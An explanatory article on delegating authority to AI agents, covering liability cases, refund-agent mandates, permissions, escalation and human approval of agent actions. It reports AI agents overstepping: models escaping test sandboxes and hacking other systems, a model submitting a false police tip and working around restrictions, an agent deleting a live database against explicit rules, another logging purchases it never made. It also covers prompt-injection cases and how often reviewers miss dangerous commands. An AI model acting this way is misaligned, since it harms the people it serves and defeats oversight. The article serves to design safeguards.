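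On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it, and that the designation before her was illegal. By then the government had backed away from the claim about back doors and conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, but it still said it couldn't trust Anthropic to protect the integrity of its models. Lin accepted that the department may choose any vendor it likes, but she found that distrust based largely on public criticism didn't justify such broad penalties.

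In the latest ruling, on 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had enough grounds to consider the continued use of Claude in its systems a national-security risk covered by law. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), but the ruling still stood in mid-November. The courts applied different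 statutes, so the later decision doesn't simply overturn the earlier one.

Both sides have a point about influence. Anthropic couldn't intervene in a model that was already running, but it had trained that model, would train the next one and had written the terms for its use. A buyer who can't fully understand a model has to trust the supplier on all three, and testing reduces the need for trust but doesn't remove it. What the buyer may do about this is a separate question. Anthropic's lawyer argued at the May hearing that a government dissatisfied with the model could simply not buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

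The retailer is more exposed than the department was. Its agent probably runs on the seller's computers, where the seller may be able to change it, suspend it or read its work. Even a supplier that isn't hostile can cause trouble. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests because of settings Anthropic had chosen for the general public. Lin found no sign that anyone had intended this, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix it.

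### Who answers for an overstep

When an executive exceeds their authority, the company often has to honour the deal anyway. The executive lacks actual authority, which depends on what the principal (here, the company) has told the agent, but may still have apparent authority. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, an agent with apparent authority can bind the principal. An agent has apparent authority if an outsider reasonably believes that the agent has authority and the belief is traceable to something the principal said or did.

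In the English case *Freeman & Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties* (1964), a director called Kapoor hired a firm of architects on behalf of a property company. The board had never appointed him managing director but had let him act as one, so the Court of Appeal held that the company had to pay the architects.

An internal limit may therefore do nothing to protect the retailer against customers' claims. The agent's mandate caps refunds at $100, but customers haven't seen it. If the agent promises a customer $180 in a chat window under the retailer's logo, the customer has good reason to believe it, and the retailer may well owe the money. A clear notice beside the window that staff must confirm refunds over $100 would help, because the customer would find it harder to claim that they reasonably believed the promise. A customer who got the promise by hiding instructions to the agent in white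 text could hardly make that claim.

An AI agent isn't legally an agent, because only a person can be one. The commentary in the *Restatement* treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so the retailer can't argue that somebody else made the promise. An executive who exceeds their actual authority may have to compensate the company, and sometimes the outsider as well. But the refund agent has no money, so the retailer can recover its loss only from the supplier, and only if the contract or the general law allows it. In EqualAI's simulated crisis, the vendor contracts didn't specify who is responsible when an agent makes a mistake.

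#### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known decision about a company's responsibility for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Its answer linked to a page with the actual policy, which didn't allow reductions after the trip. Air Canada refused to pay the difference.

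Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. It ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

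The decision is well known but narrow. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind courts. It based its ruling on negligent misrepresentation rather than apparent authority, finding that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. A retailer that had tested its agent thoroughly might have a better defence against a negligence claim, but the testing wouldn't necessarily help if a customer argued that the agent had made a binding promise.

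#### What has followed

Later developments have mostly made it harder to blame the software. As Vogel notes, California law now prevents companies from escaping civil liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. The claimant still has to prove the rest of the case, including that the system caused the harm. Suppliers may also be liable. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California let a job applicant pursue a discrimination claim against a company that sells applicant-screening software, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent.

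The law is less settled when an agent does something unasked that would be a crime if a person did it. In summer 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, reported that nobody was sure who would be liable. One difficulty is intent, because the main US anti-hacking law applies to people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that such laws are poorly equipped to cover agents (Zweifel-Keegan, *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed extending the law to developers and operators whose agents recklessly cause damage.

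Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, thinks existing law can deal with most of this. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he objected to treating AI agents as people, which he sees as a way for companies to avoid liability. He argued that when somebody tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He added that when AI companies have said a system escaped human control, audit trails later showed that it had followed someone's instructions. Within days, there were reports that the FTC had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI evaluator METR.

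His account of the facts is too simple. The agent at PocketOS broke explicit safety rules, and agents in AuthorizationBench took actions their principals hadn't requested in almost a fifth of runs. But his conclusion doesn't depend on that account. PocketOS's agent could delete the database only because people had left a usable token where it could access it and the cloud platform didn't ask for confirmation. Those people could have prevented the loss whether or not the agent was following instructions.

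Ferguson doesn't want suppliers to answer for everything their products do, either. Brinsa points out that Ferguson dissented in 2024 from an FTC case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. Ferguson argued that a supplier isn't liable merely because customers could misuse its product. On the same day, he supported a case against DoNotPay for misleading consumers about what its AI could do. Together, these positions suggest that a supplier faces more legal risk from overselling an agent than from building one that somebody misuses, and that the company using the agent can expect questions about what it told the agent to do. These are one official's views on enforcement, and no court has adopted them.

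### Limits, enforcement and a named person

The retailer has to write down much of what it would leave to an executive's common sense. "Be reasonable about late returns" might be enough for a manager with twenty years' experience in shops, but the agent needs a number of days and a list of exceptions. If customers might rely on what the agent tells them, the retailer should also publish the limits that matter to them, because a limit known only to staff may not hold up in a dispute.

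Since the agent has nothing to lose, something outside it must also enforce the limits. An executive who has signed a rule against payments over $100 will usually obey it even if the bank would allow a larger one. For the agent, the retailer should set the payment software to block payments over $100.

Finally, someone has to answer for the decision in the executive's place. Since 2016, British banks have had to give regulators a statement of what each senior manager is responsible for, and a manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in that area can face a personal penalty. A retailer can write a similar one-page statement that names one person who answers for the refund agent and a deputy who covers absences.

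Naming a responsible person does little unless that person has power over the agent. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame for a failure in an automated system tends to fall on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over it. To avoid this, the retailer should let the responsible person suspend the agent without asking anyone, refuse changes to its mandate, and spend a few hours a week reviewing its refunds. Someone must also be able to stop the agent overnight, or it should stop paying refunds when the office closes.

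## Writing the mandate and enforcing it with permissions

Most sizable companies already write down who may commit their money. A delegation-of-authority table gives each job title a limit for each kind of decision. At the invented retailer, a clerk may refund up to $200, a team leader up to $500 and the head of customer service up to $5,000. These tables usually come with a few rules against evasion, such as a ban on splitting a payment in two to stay under a limit.

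If the retailer adds a row for its refund agent, the row has to refer to a longer document, because one number isn't enough for an agent that lacks a clerk's common sense. The document also covers, for example, whose orders the agent may read and where it may send money.

### A mandate for the refund agent

In this invented example, the agent has kept a clean record under its $100 limit, and the retailer raises the limit to $200 and writes a full mandate.

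| Line | Mandate |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Settle customers' refund claims under the current returns policy |
| Permitted actions | Read a claim and its order; ask the customer for missing details; pay a refund; refuse a claim and tell the customer how to reach staff; pass a claim to staff |
| Anything not listed | Not permitted; the agent may ask the responsible person |
| Limit per refund | $200 per order, counting earlier refunds on the same order |
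| Limit per day | $5,000 across all copies of the agent |
| Data | The order, delivery record and photographs for the claim in hand; no full card numbers |
| Counterparties | The customer who placed the order; money goes only to the original payment method |
| Evidence | A matching order and delivery record, plus a photograph for damage claims above $50 |
| Escalation conditions | A claim above a limit; records that contradict each other; a third claim in 90 days; any mention of injury, hardship or legal action |
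| Other agents | May send photographs to an image-checking agent, which may not pay anyone or contact customers |
| Expiry | 28 February 2027, or earlier if the model, tools or returns policy change |
| Responsible person | The head of customer service, or a named deputy; either can suspend the agent alone |

The purpose helps people interpret the other lines but doesn't authorise anything. A $25 voucher might well help settle an angry customer's claim, but vouchers aren't among the permitted actions, so the agent would overstep by issuing one.

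The limit applies to each order, not each payment, so that the agent can't get around it by splitting a refund.

The daily limit should be high enough that ordinary variation doesn't trigger it. If refunds average $50 with a standard deviation of $40, and about 60 arrive at random each day, the daily total has a standard deviation of about $500 (the square root of 60 × (50² + 40²)). A $5,000 limit is then four standard deviations above the usual $3,000. Chance alone would almost never push the total that high, although a holiday sale could, so reaching the limit can also serve as an alarm. The limit also caps the damage from an attack. An attacker with complete control of the agent could steal $5,000 a day, or $15,000 over a long weekend if nobody was watching.

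The mandate's expiry date forces somebody to decide whether the arrangement should continue, but only if the agent's access ends on the same day. Otherwise the agent can keep acting after the mandate expires without anybody having decided that it should.

### Published models for a mandate

The retailer can base its mandate on an existing template. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), written with the consultancy Capgemini, proposes an "Agent Capability and Authorization Profile" for each use of an agent. The profile has seven sections: identity and scope, operating context, authority, controls, evaluation evidence, monitoring, and sign-offs. The authority section lists the agent's actions as permitted, conditional or prohibited, and names a checkpoint and an approver for every action with serious consequences.

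The most useful part of the profile is the requirement that every limit on the agent's authority have a technical enforcement point before the design counts as complete. Critical limits must not depend solely on another AI system. The World Economic Forum also suggests capping the agent's own running costs, because an agent stuck in a loop can run up a large bill even if it pays no refunds.

Jonny Holmström (2026), in *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier*, proposes a shorter form that he calls a delegation contract. (He is an information systems researcher at Umeå University, not the economist behind the model of capped discretion.) The contract is an internal record of what an agent may do in one workflow, not a legal agreement. It places the agent in one of three tiers. In the first the agent only advises, in the second it acts only after specified checks succeed, and in the third it completes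 a class of routine actions without prior approval. The refund agent belongs in the second tier because it needs matching records before it can pay.

Holmström's worked example is an agent that answers billing enquiries. It may send a standard message about the status of an invoice and change the code that routes a case to a department. It may not waive fees, alter payment terms, close complaints from customers in hardship or make legal statements. These tasks can all appear on the same screen, and an agent that is good at one may be bad at the next. He is therefore most worried about agents that perform well but have no written limits, because each success makes it tempting to give them more work before anyone has decided what they may do.

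Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It is guidance for a whole organisation, not a form for one agent. It covers limiting risks before deployment, making people accountable, applying technical controls, and helping users act responsibly. Helping users act responsibly matters to the retailer because customers may rely on what the agent promises.

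For one refund agent, the best starting point is probably Holmström's form with an extra column for how the retailer enforces each limit. The World Economic Forum's longer profile suits a bank whose risk department has to compare fifty agents. Neither publication tests whether agents overstep less when their principals fill in the form. The World Economic Forum drew on workshops and interviews, while Holmström reasons from earlier research and a hypothetical case. The closest evidence is Qu and colleagues' test of consent statements, which suggests that stating the limits helps, though perhaps only a little.

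### Permitted actions or forbidden ones

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. It was running an automated test in which it had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It reached a police website that asks the public for information about unsolved killings, and filled in the form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description.

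Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data and making destructive submissions. Bot Mutiny quotes the company's account that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". The list is quite sensible, and the people who wrote it had evidently thought about what could go wrong on a random web page, but it didn't prohibit lying to the police.

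The harm was small because the website marked the tip as spam and it never reached investigators. But The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the incident only on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, a delay the department called unacceptable. Anthropic shut down the testing process responsible and turned off live internet access for all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring caught such behaviour.

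It is harder than it should be to say whether the model overstepped. Anthropic classes the incident as Claude submitting a form "when it should not have", but Anthropic had asked for example tasks on web pages, and filling in a form is an obvious one. A list of forbidden actions allows this argument because it implies that everything else is permitted.

If a mandate lists permitted actions, anything the writer forgets is forbidden. Suppose the retailer's payment service has 40 functions and the manager overlooks two. The agent can't use those two, and at worst it has to ask for one it needs, which alerts the manager to the gap. If the mandate lists forbidden functions instead, the agent can use both, and the manager may find out only when money has gone. The difference grows as suppliers add functions. If the payment service introduces store credit, an agent with a list of forbidden actions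 can start issuing it the same day.

An agent restricted to a list of permitted actions stops more often for actions that nobody would have minded. Such a list is also harder to write for open-ended work. Anthropic wanted its model to come up with tasks that nobody had planned, and a complete list would have prevented that. Anthropic could still have let the model read any page but submit forms only on sites that the company controlled.

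A few prohibitions remain useful because permitted actions can be broad. "Ask the customer for missing details" includes asking for a password, so the retailer may want to forbid that explicitly. The mandate also needs a default for actions on neither list. The World Economic Forum's profile requires the organisation to sort all actions into three categories, but this doesn't cover actions that nobody thought of. The third line of the refund mandate provides a default, and the "allow", "ask" or "never" rules that people write for their personal agents need one too.

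A clearer list would not have prevented every incident that Anthropic disclosed. In a separate case, a model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026). Anthropic describes most of the behaviour it reported as "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. An agent that does this needs limits it can't work around, however well its instructions are worded.

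### Vague goals and dishonest requests

A principal can give the agent a goal, such as keeping refund costs down, and let it work out how to meet that goal instead of listing the actions to take. Experiments that Nils Köbis and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025 suggest that delegating this way changes people's requests as well as the results.

The main task was to report the result of a die roll. Higher numbers paid more, so participants could make money by lying. Some reported the numbers themselves, and others delegated the reporting to a machine. In one version of the delegation, participants wrote explicit rules for what the machine should report after each roll. In another, they chose the data to train it on. In the third, they only set a dial somewhere between maximising accuracy and maximising profit.

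About 95% of participants were honest when they reported the die rolls themselves. This fell to about three quarters with explicit rules, about half with training data, and fewer than one in six with a dial they could turn towards profit. Writing "if the die shows 2, report 6" makes the lie hard to ignore, while people using the dial never have to spell it out.

The experiments studied dishonest principals rather than disobedient agents, and the stakes were small. The dial also let people explicitly choose profit over accuracy, which few real instructions do. Even if the retailer's manager has no wish to cheat anyone, an agent whose mandate is to "minimise refund costs" could do so by refusing valid claims, and the manager would benefit without having asked for that. A manager who had to write "refuse valid claims from customers who seem unlikely to complain" would probably reconsider.

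In further experiments, participants gave instructions in ordinary language to people or to language models. The models were far more likely than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Adding warnings to the models' instructions reduced this dishonesty, especially when the warnings specifically forbade cheating on the task, but usually didn't eliminate it. Newer models may refuse more often, but the retailer still shouldn't count on its agent to object to a bad mandate as a clerk might.

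### The delegation envelope

Even a good list of permitted actions leaves the agent to decide whether a particular case fits. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, describe this decision with what they call a delegation envelope, the set of actions that a principal has authorised in advance. An action *a* is inside the envelope if it meets four conditions:

*D* = {*a* ∈ *A* : *σ*(*a*) ∧ *ε*(*a*) ∧ *π*(*a*) ∧ *ι*(*a*)}

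*A* is the set of actions available to the agent, and ∧ means "and". An action meets condition *σ* if it fits what the principal is asking for, *ε* if it rests on acceptable evidence, *π* if it follows a permitted method, and *ι* if the agent has the authority to take it. The agent takes actions inside the envelope, asks about those at the edge, and must either escalate the decision or do nothing when an action falls outside.

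One example is an agent that rebooks a business trip after a meeting moves. It may act alone if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. It must use the current travel policy and fares less than 15 minutes old. Within these limits, it can reserve a fare and draft a message to the traveller. It should ask about an increase close to the $200 cap, and it may not change an international trip without approval.

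The formula only sorts actions into those in the set and those outside it, so the principal has to decide how close to the edge an action must be before the agent asks. For a $195 refund on a well-documented claim, asking would waste a clerk's time. Asking makes more sense when the agent is unsure whether a condition holds, and Armesto and Kolb's second version of the envelope allows for this. The agent may act only if the probability that all four conditions hold is at least *α*(*R*(*a*)), where *R*(*a*) measures how serious the action is and *α* never falls as *R* rises. More serious actions therefore need at least as much certainty, and usually more.

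The principal has to choose *α*, and one simple way is to compare costs. Let *p* be the probability that the agent is authorised to pay a refund of *L* dollars, and suppose that an unauthorised payment loses the whole amount. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*L*. If asking a clerk costs *c* and always gives the right answer, the agent should act without asking only if (1 − *p*)*L* ≤ *c*, or *p* ≥ 1 − *c*/*L*. If each question costs $4, for example, the agent needs to be at least 80% sure before it pays $20, and at least 98% sure before it pays $200.

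The agent needs to be confident enough that all four conditions hold together, not just that each one does. If it is 95% sure of each, and its doubts are independent, it is only about 81% sure that all four hold (0.95⁴). That would be just enough for the $20 refund but not for the $200 one.

The calculation depends on an accurate estimate of *p* from the agent. Models can be confident and wrong, and fraudsters try to mislead them. The retailer can check the estimates against its closed cases. Among claims to which the agent assigns 98% confidence, clerks should disagree with the agent on about 2%. Until the retailer has made this check, fixed rules such as requiring a "matching order and delivery record" are safer than a threshold on the agent's confidence.

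An envelope also has to cover sequences of actions. In an example from Armesto and Kolb, an institution lets the same person draft payment instructions and approve payments, but not both for the same payment. Similarly, an agent that may both update a customer's card details and pay refunds can be tricked into changing the card and then sending money to it. The retailer's mandate avoids this by not letting the agent change card details.

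The paper is a proposal without experiments, by two executives of a firm that develops related systems, but it contains a measure the retailer could use. Rewording the mandate without changing its meaning should not change the set of cases in which the agent acts. Suppose the agent acts on 60 of 100 test claims under each of two wordings, but only 55 of them are the same claims. It then acts on 65 claims under at least one wording, and on 10 of those under only one, so the stability of the envelope is 1 − 10/65, or about 85%. The retailer can use those 10 claims to find which lines to clarify.

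### From the mandate to permissions

During an internal security test in 2025, staff at the software company ServiceNow talked an AI agent into changing employees' salaries. Cross (2026), in *ServiceNow Limits AI Agent Access After Salary Glitch*, recounts the test from a magazine interview with the company's technology chief, Pat Casey. The agent, which staff had built to handle routine personnel requests, wasn't supposed to change anyone's pay, but it had access to a function that could write to the pay database, and nothing stopped it from using it. With read access alone, the agent could have revealed a salary but not changed one, so Cross isn't quite right to conclude that read access to salary records can be turned into write access.

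The retailer can ask what would stop the agent from breaking each line of its mandate. Software can partly enforce most lines.

| Line | Permission that enforces it | What the software can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | The agent's account can use only the five listed functions | Whether a message to a customer promises something extra |
| $200 per order | The payment system adds up refunds on the order and blocks any excess | Whether the customer deserved the money |
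| $5,000 per day | The payment system keeps one total for all copies | Whether a high total comes from a sale or from fraud |
| Data | The database returns only records for the open claim | What the agent uses them for |
| Counterparties | The payment system pays only the original payment method | Whether the person writing is really the customer |
| Escalation conditions | The payment system blocks a third claim in 90 days | Whether a customer is hinting at legal action |
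| Other agents | The image checker receives one photograph and no payment access | Whether its verdict is right |
| Expiry | The agent's access ends on 28 February | Whether a change to the returns policy is big enough to matter |

The purpose is missing from the table because no permission corresponds to it.

#### Identity and credentials

The agent should have its own account. If it shared a login with the head of customer service, it would be able to refund $5,000 at a time, and the records wouldn't show which of the two had made a payment. The retailer also couldn't shut the agent out without locking out the head of customer service.

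An account gets its access from credentials, such as passwords and digital tokens. The token that PocketOS's coding agent used to delete the live database in April 2026 was meant for adding and removing web domains, according to the company's founder, Jer Crane. The hosting company didn't limit its tokens to particular functions, so this one could also be used to delete stored data, which Crane hadn't known.

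With a narrower token, the same mistake would have produced only an error message. The refund agent's token should work only for the five permitted functions and expire after, say, an hour, when the agent's software has to request another. Anyone who steals the token can then use it for at most an hour instead of a year. On 28 February, when the mandate expires, the retailer's login system stops issuing new tokens, so nobody has to remember to end the agent's access.

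Narrowing the agent's own token isn't enough, because the agent may find another, as PocketOS's agent did in an unrelated file. The retailer should therefore run its agent on a machine that holds no other credentials, and check this by searching the machine's files before the agent runs. It should also keep backups where the agent's account can't reach them, since PocketOS lost its backups too.

#### Limits in the payment system

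The payment system has to add up spending and check it against the limits, because an agent that keeps its own total may lose track of it. Vendo, the vending agent that *Fortune* tested, recorded purchases it had never made.

Even a payment system can get this wrong if several copies of the agent work at once. Suppose the day's total is $4,850, and two copies each request a $150 refund at the same moment. If the system checks both requests before it records either, each appears to bring the total exactly to the $5,000 limit, and the retailer pays out $5,150. That excess is trivial, but with two hundred copies it could be nearly $30,000. To prevent this, the system should check the total and add the new amount in a single step, so that the second request is checked against a total that includes the first.

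A system that blocks a refund should send the agent the reason and a next step, such as "over the limit, pass to staff". An agent that gets only an error may look for another way to issue the refund.

#### Narrower rights for other agents

An agent often hands part of its work to another. The World Economic Forum recommends giving the second agent only the permissions that both agents hold. If the refund agent may read orders and pay refunds, and the image checker may read orders and photographs, the image checker can read only orders while it works for the refund agent. For the image checker to see photographs, the retailer has to give the refund agent access to them too, as the mandate does.

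An agent that delegates a task can't pass on powers it doesn't have, and it can't use a helper's greater powers. Without this rule, a fraudster seeking a $900 refund that exceeds the refund agent's limit might get that agent to request it from a finance agent with a higher limit.

Intersecting permissions doesn't limit combined spending. If the refund agent starts five helpers and each has a limit of $5,000 a day, every helper stays within its parent's permissions, but together they can spend $25,000 a day. They need to share one daily limit. The retailer should also limit how many helpers the agent may start, because each one adds running costs even if it can't pay anyone.

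The image checker needs less access than the intersection allows: one photograph for a few minutes, and none of the order.

#### Changing the limits

Cross reports Casey's advice to treat changes to an agent's instructions, model and tools like changes to any important software, with a record of each version, tests and formal approval. Some changes need less scrutiny than others. Armesto and Kolb point out that if a principal only adds conditions and leaves the available actions unchanged, the new envelope can't contain anything that the old one didn't. The retailer could therefore let the head of customer service lower the $200 limit on the spot but require a second signature to raise it. A new tool always needs the fuller review, even if it comes with stricter rules, because it adds actions that nobody has considered.

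Tightening a limit can still cause a different kind of harm. If the retailer cut the limit to $20 during a holiday sale, the agent would send most claims to staff, and customers would wait.

### Signed payment mandates

When the agent's principal and the payment system belong to different organisations, the payment system needs a way to check what the principal authorised. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025 with more than 60 partners, uses digital signatures for this. A signature made with the principal's private key lets others check who approved a document and whether it has changed since.

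The original version has three kinds of signed mandate. If the buyer is present, they sign a cart mandate for exact items at an exact price. If the agent will buy something later on its own, the buyer signs an intent mandate with conditions such as a maximum price and an expiry date. A payment mandate then shows the card network and the bank that an agent was involved and whether the buyer was present.

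The retailer may first encounter these mandates as a seller. Suppose a customer's agent buys a $140 lamp and the customer complains that they wanted something cheaper. If the customer signed a cart mandate for that lamp at $140, the retailer can show that the customer agreed to the purchase. If the customer signed an intent mandate with a limit of $80, the agent exceeded it, and the retailer should have refused the order.

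The protocol is for purchases, but the retailer could use the same technique for its own refunds. The head of customer service would sign the limits, and the payment system would accept a refund only if it came with a valid signature and fell within the limits. An agent that had misread its instructions, or an outsider who had rewritten them, couldn't raise the limits without the manager's key.

A signature doesn't help with conditions that only a person can judge. If a customer signs an intent mandate for "a lamp that suits a small bedroom, under $80", software can check the price, but the agent still decides what suits a bedroom. A signature also doesn't help much if the agent drafts the mandate and the customer signs without reading it. If the agent misunderstood the request, the customer has now signed the wrong instructions, which may leave them worse off in a dispute than having no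 mandate.

### Limits that depend on meaning

The entries in the last column of the permissions table all depend on facts about the world or on what words mean. Software can compare a number with a limit or a card with the one on file, but those comparisons can't show whether a lamp arrived broken or whether a message amounts to a promise. If a prompt injection gets the agent to pay a false $150 claim, the payment breaks none of the limits in the payment system. Similarly, a permission to submit forms on a police website would allow an invented tip as well as a true one.

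The retailer could require a reason code for every refund and block any refund without one, but that wouldn't solve this problem because the agent chooses the code. An agent that accepts a customer's false story will mistakenly enter "damaged in transit", and one that prioritizes pleasing the customer may enter whatever code gets the refund approved.

Sometimes the retailer can replace the condition with one that software can check. "Pay only if the lamp arrived broken" might become "pay only if the courier recorded damage or the customer sent a photograph". Holmström's billing agent has a similar condition: it can't send a message until the invoice matches the ledger. The substitute is never quite equivalent to the original. Some honest customers will have thrown the broken lamp away before taking a photograph, and a dishonest customer can send a photograph of someone else's broken lamp.

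The retailer can also stop the agent from writing its own messages and have it choose from 30 approved replies, filling in the name, order number and amount. The agent could then no longer promise a customer a free lamp for life. It would also answer unusual questions clumsily, so this approach suits messages about money better than the rest of the conversation.

The remaining conditions, such as hints of legal action, require a person or a system to read the case and judge it. A search for "lawyer" and "court" would catch the obvious hints, but it would also stop a customer who lives on Court Street and miss "my sister does this for a living and she's very interested in your emails". The mandate can require the agent to escalate that message, but permissions can't make the agent recognise the threat.

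## When a person must approve

Software can block a $300 refund, but a person still has to decide whether the customer should get it. Escalation works only if the agent passes on the right cases and the person reviews them properly, which experiments in 2026 suggest people often fail to do.

### Conditions for escalation

An organisation can require its agent to escalate when a lot of money is at stake, the action is irreversible, the case is unfamiliar, instructions conflict or the agent is uncertain. The retailer might adopt the following rules, in which the figures are invented.

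| Reason to escalate | Rule for the refund agent | What detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | The refund would take the order's total above $200 | The payment system |
| Irreversibility | The agent wants to refuse a claim on the last day for returns | The order system |
| Novelty | The retailer has had fewer than 20 claims about this product | The order system |
| Conflicting instructions | The policy allows returns for 30 days, but a holiday notice says 60 | The agent |
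| Uncertainty | The photograph may show a different lamp from the one in the order | The agent |

The rules about amounts, dates and earlier claims work even if the agent has misunderstood the case. The rules about conflicts and doubtful photographs depend on the agent noticing a problem, so they are weakest when a fraudster has fooled it. For example, an agent that accepts a forged manager's note as genuine won't notice a conflict. The retailer should still encourage the agent to ask questions. In AuthorizationBench, agents that asked first overstepped less often, though asking may not have been the reason.

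A rule that requires approval for spending over $200 is easier to apply consistently than "escalate anything risky", because people disagree about what is risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had AI models play three reviewers and judge 125 actions by a coding agent. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of them safe and the cautious one called 45 safe. Agreement among all three was moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). Human reviewers might agree more or less than these simulated ones.

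Many programmers already apply conditions like these informally. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said the same of requests they didn't expect.

### What a request must show

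An approval request is more useful when it shows the action, its effect, the authority the agent claims and the alternatives. If an agent wants to refund $240 for a broken lamp, a prompt that reads only "Approve refund?" gives the clerk almost nothing to judge.

| Part of the request | What the clerk sees (invented) |
|---|---|
| Action | Pay $240 to the card used for this order |
| Effect | The money leaves today, and the retailer can recover it only if the customer agrees; this is the customer's second refund in 90 days |
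| Authority claimed | The returns policy allows a full refund for damage in transit, but the agent's limit is $200 per order |
| Alternatives | Send a replacement lamp at a cost of $130, ask for another photograph, or refuse |

When asking for approval, many coding agents show the command they want to run but don't explain what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links such prompts to 31 of the 290 reports it examines. For example, a command that runs a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

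Even a full description of the next action may not tell a reviewer enough to decide whether to approve it. Suppose a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report, and the agent then asks for approval to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file has an ordinary name, so the reviewer can spot the problem only by knowing where the contents came from.

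Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, used cases like this to test four ways of displaying a request. They assigned 20 volunteers to each display, and each volunteer judged six harmful and six legitimate requests.

| What reviewers saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
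| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing reviewers more facts. Organising those facts around the consequence may have reduced harmful approvals by a further 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When violations depended on several linked steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 with either display. Even with the best display, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests. Half of all the requests were harmful, far more than a clerk would normally see.

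The facts in a request should come from the retailer's records, as they did in this experiment, not from the agent's account. An agent that has accepted a false story will repeat it to the clerk. The software should tie the approval to the exact payment, so that a change to the amount or the card requires a new approval.

Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users specify whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach. If the clerk rejects a $240 refund because the claim looks false, the agent could still pay $199 without asking anybody. The clerk therefore needs a way to rule out any refund on that order.

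### How often people catch a dangerous request

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes a much larger experiment. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with its coding agent. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

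Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) stopped the command. Anthropic's automated reviewer, the AI model that checks each action before it runs, stopped 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught fewer as sessions went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The automated reviewer missed 116 commands, and people caught only six of those. Using both would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%, so a person paying this little attention adds almost nothing as a second check.

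The 13.6% figure may not apply to other workplaces, because the testers were in an environment built for the study, with none of their own work at stake. Each saw only one planted command, so the results can't separate people who are always careless from those who had a brief lapse. The decline over a session looks like fatigue, but it could also reflect other differences between testers who had seen 50 prompts and those who had seen few. The comparison leaves out false alarms, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

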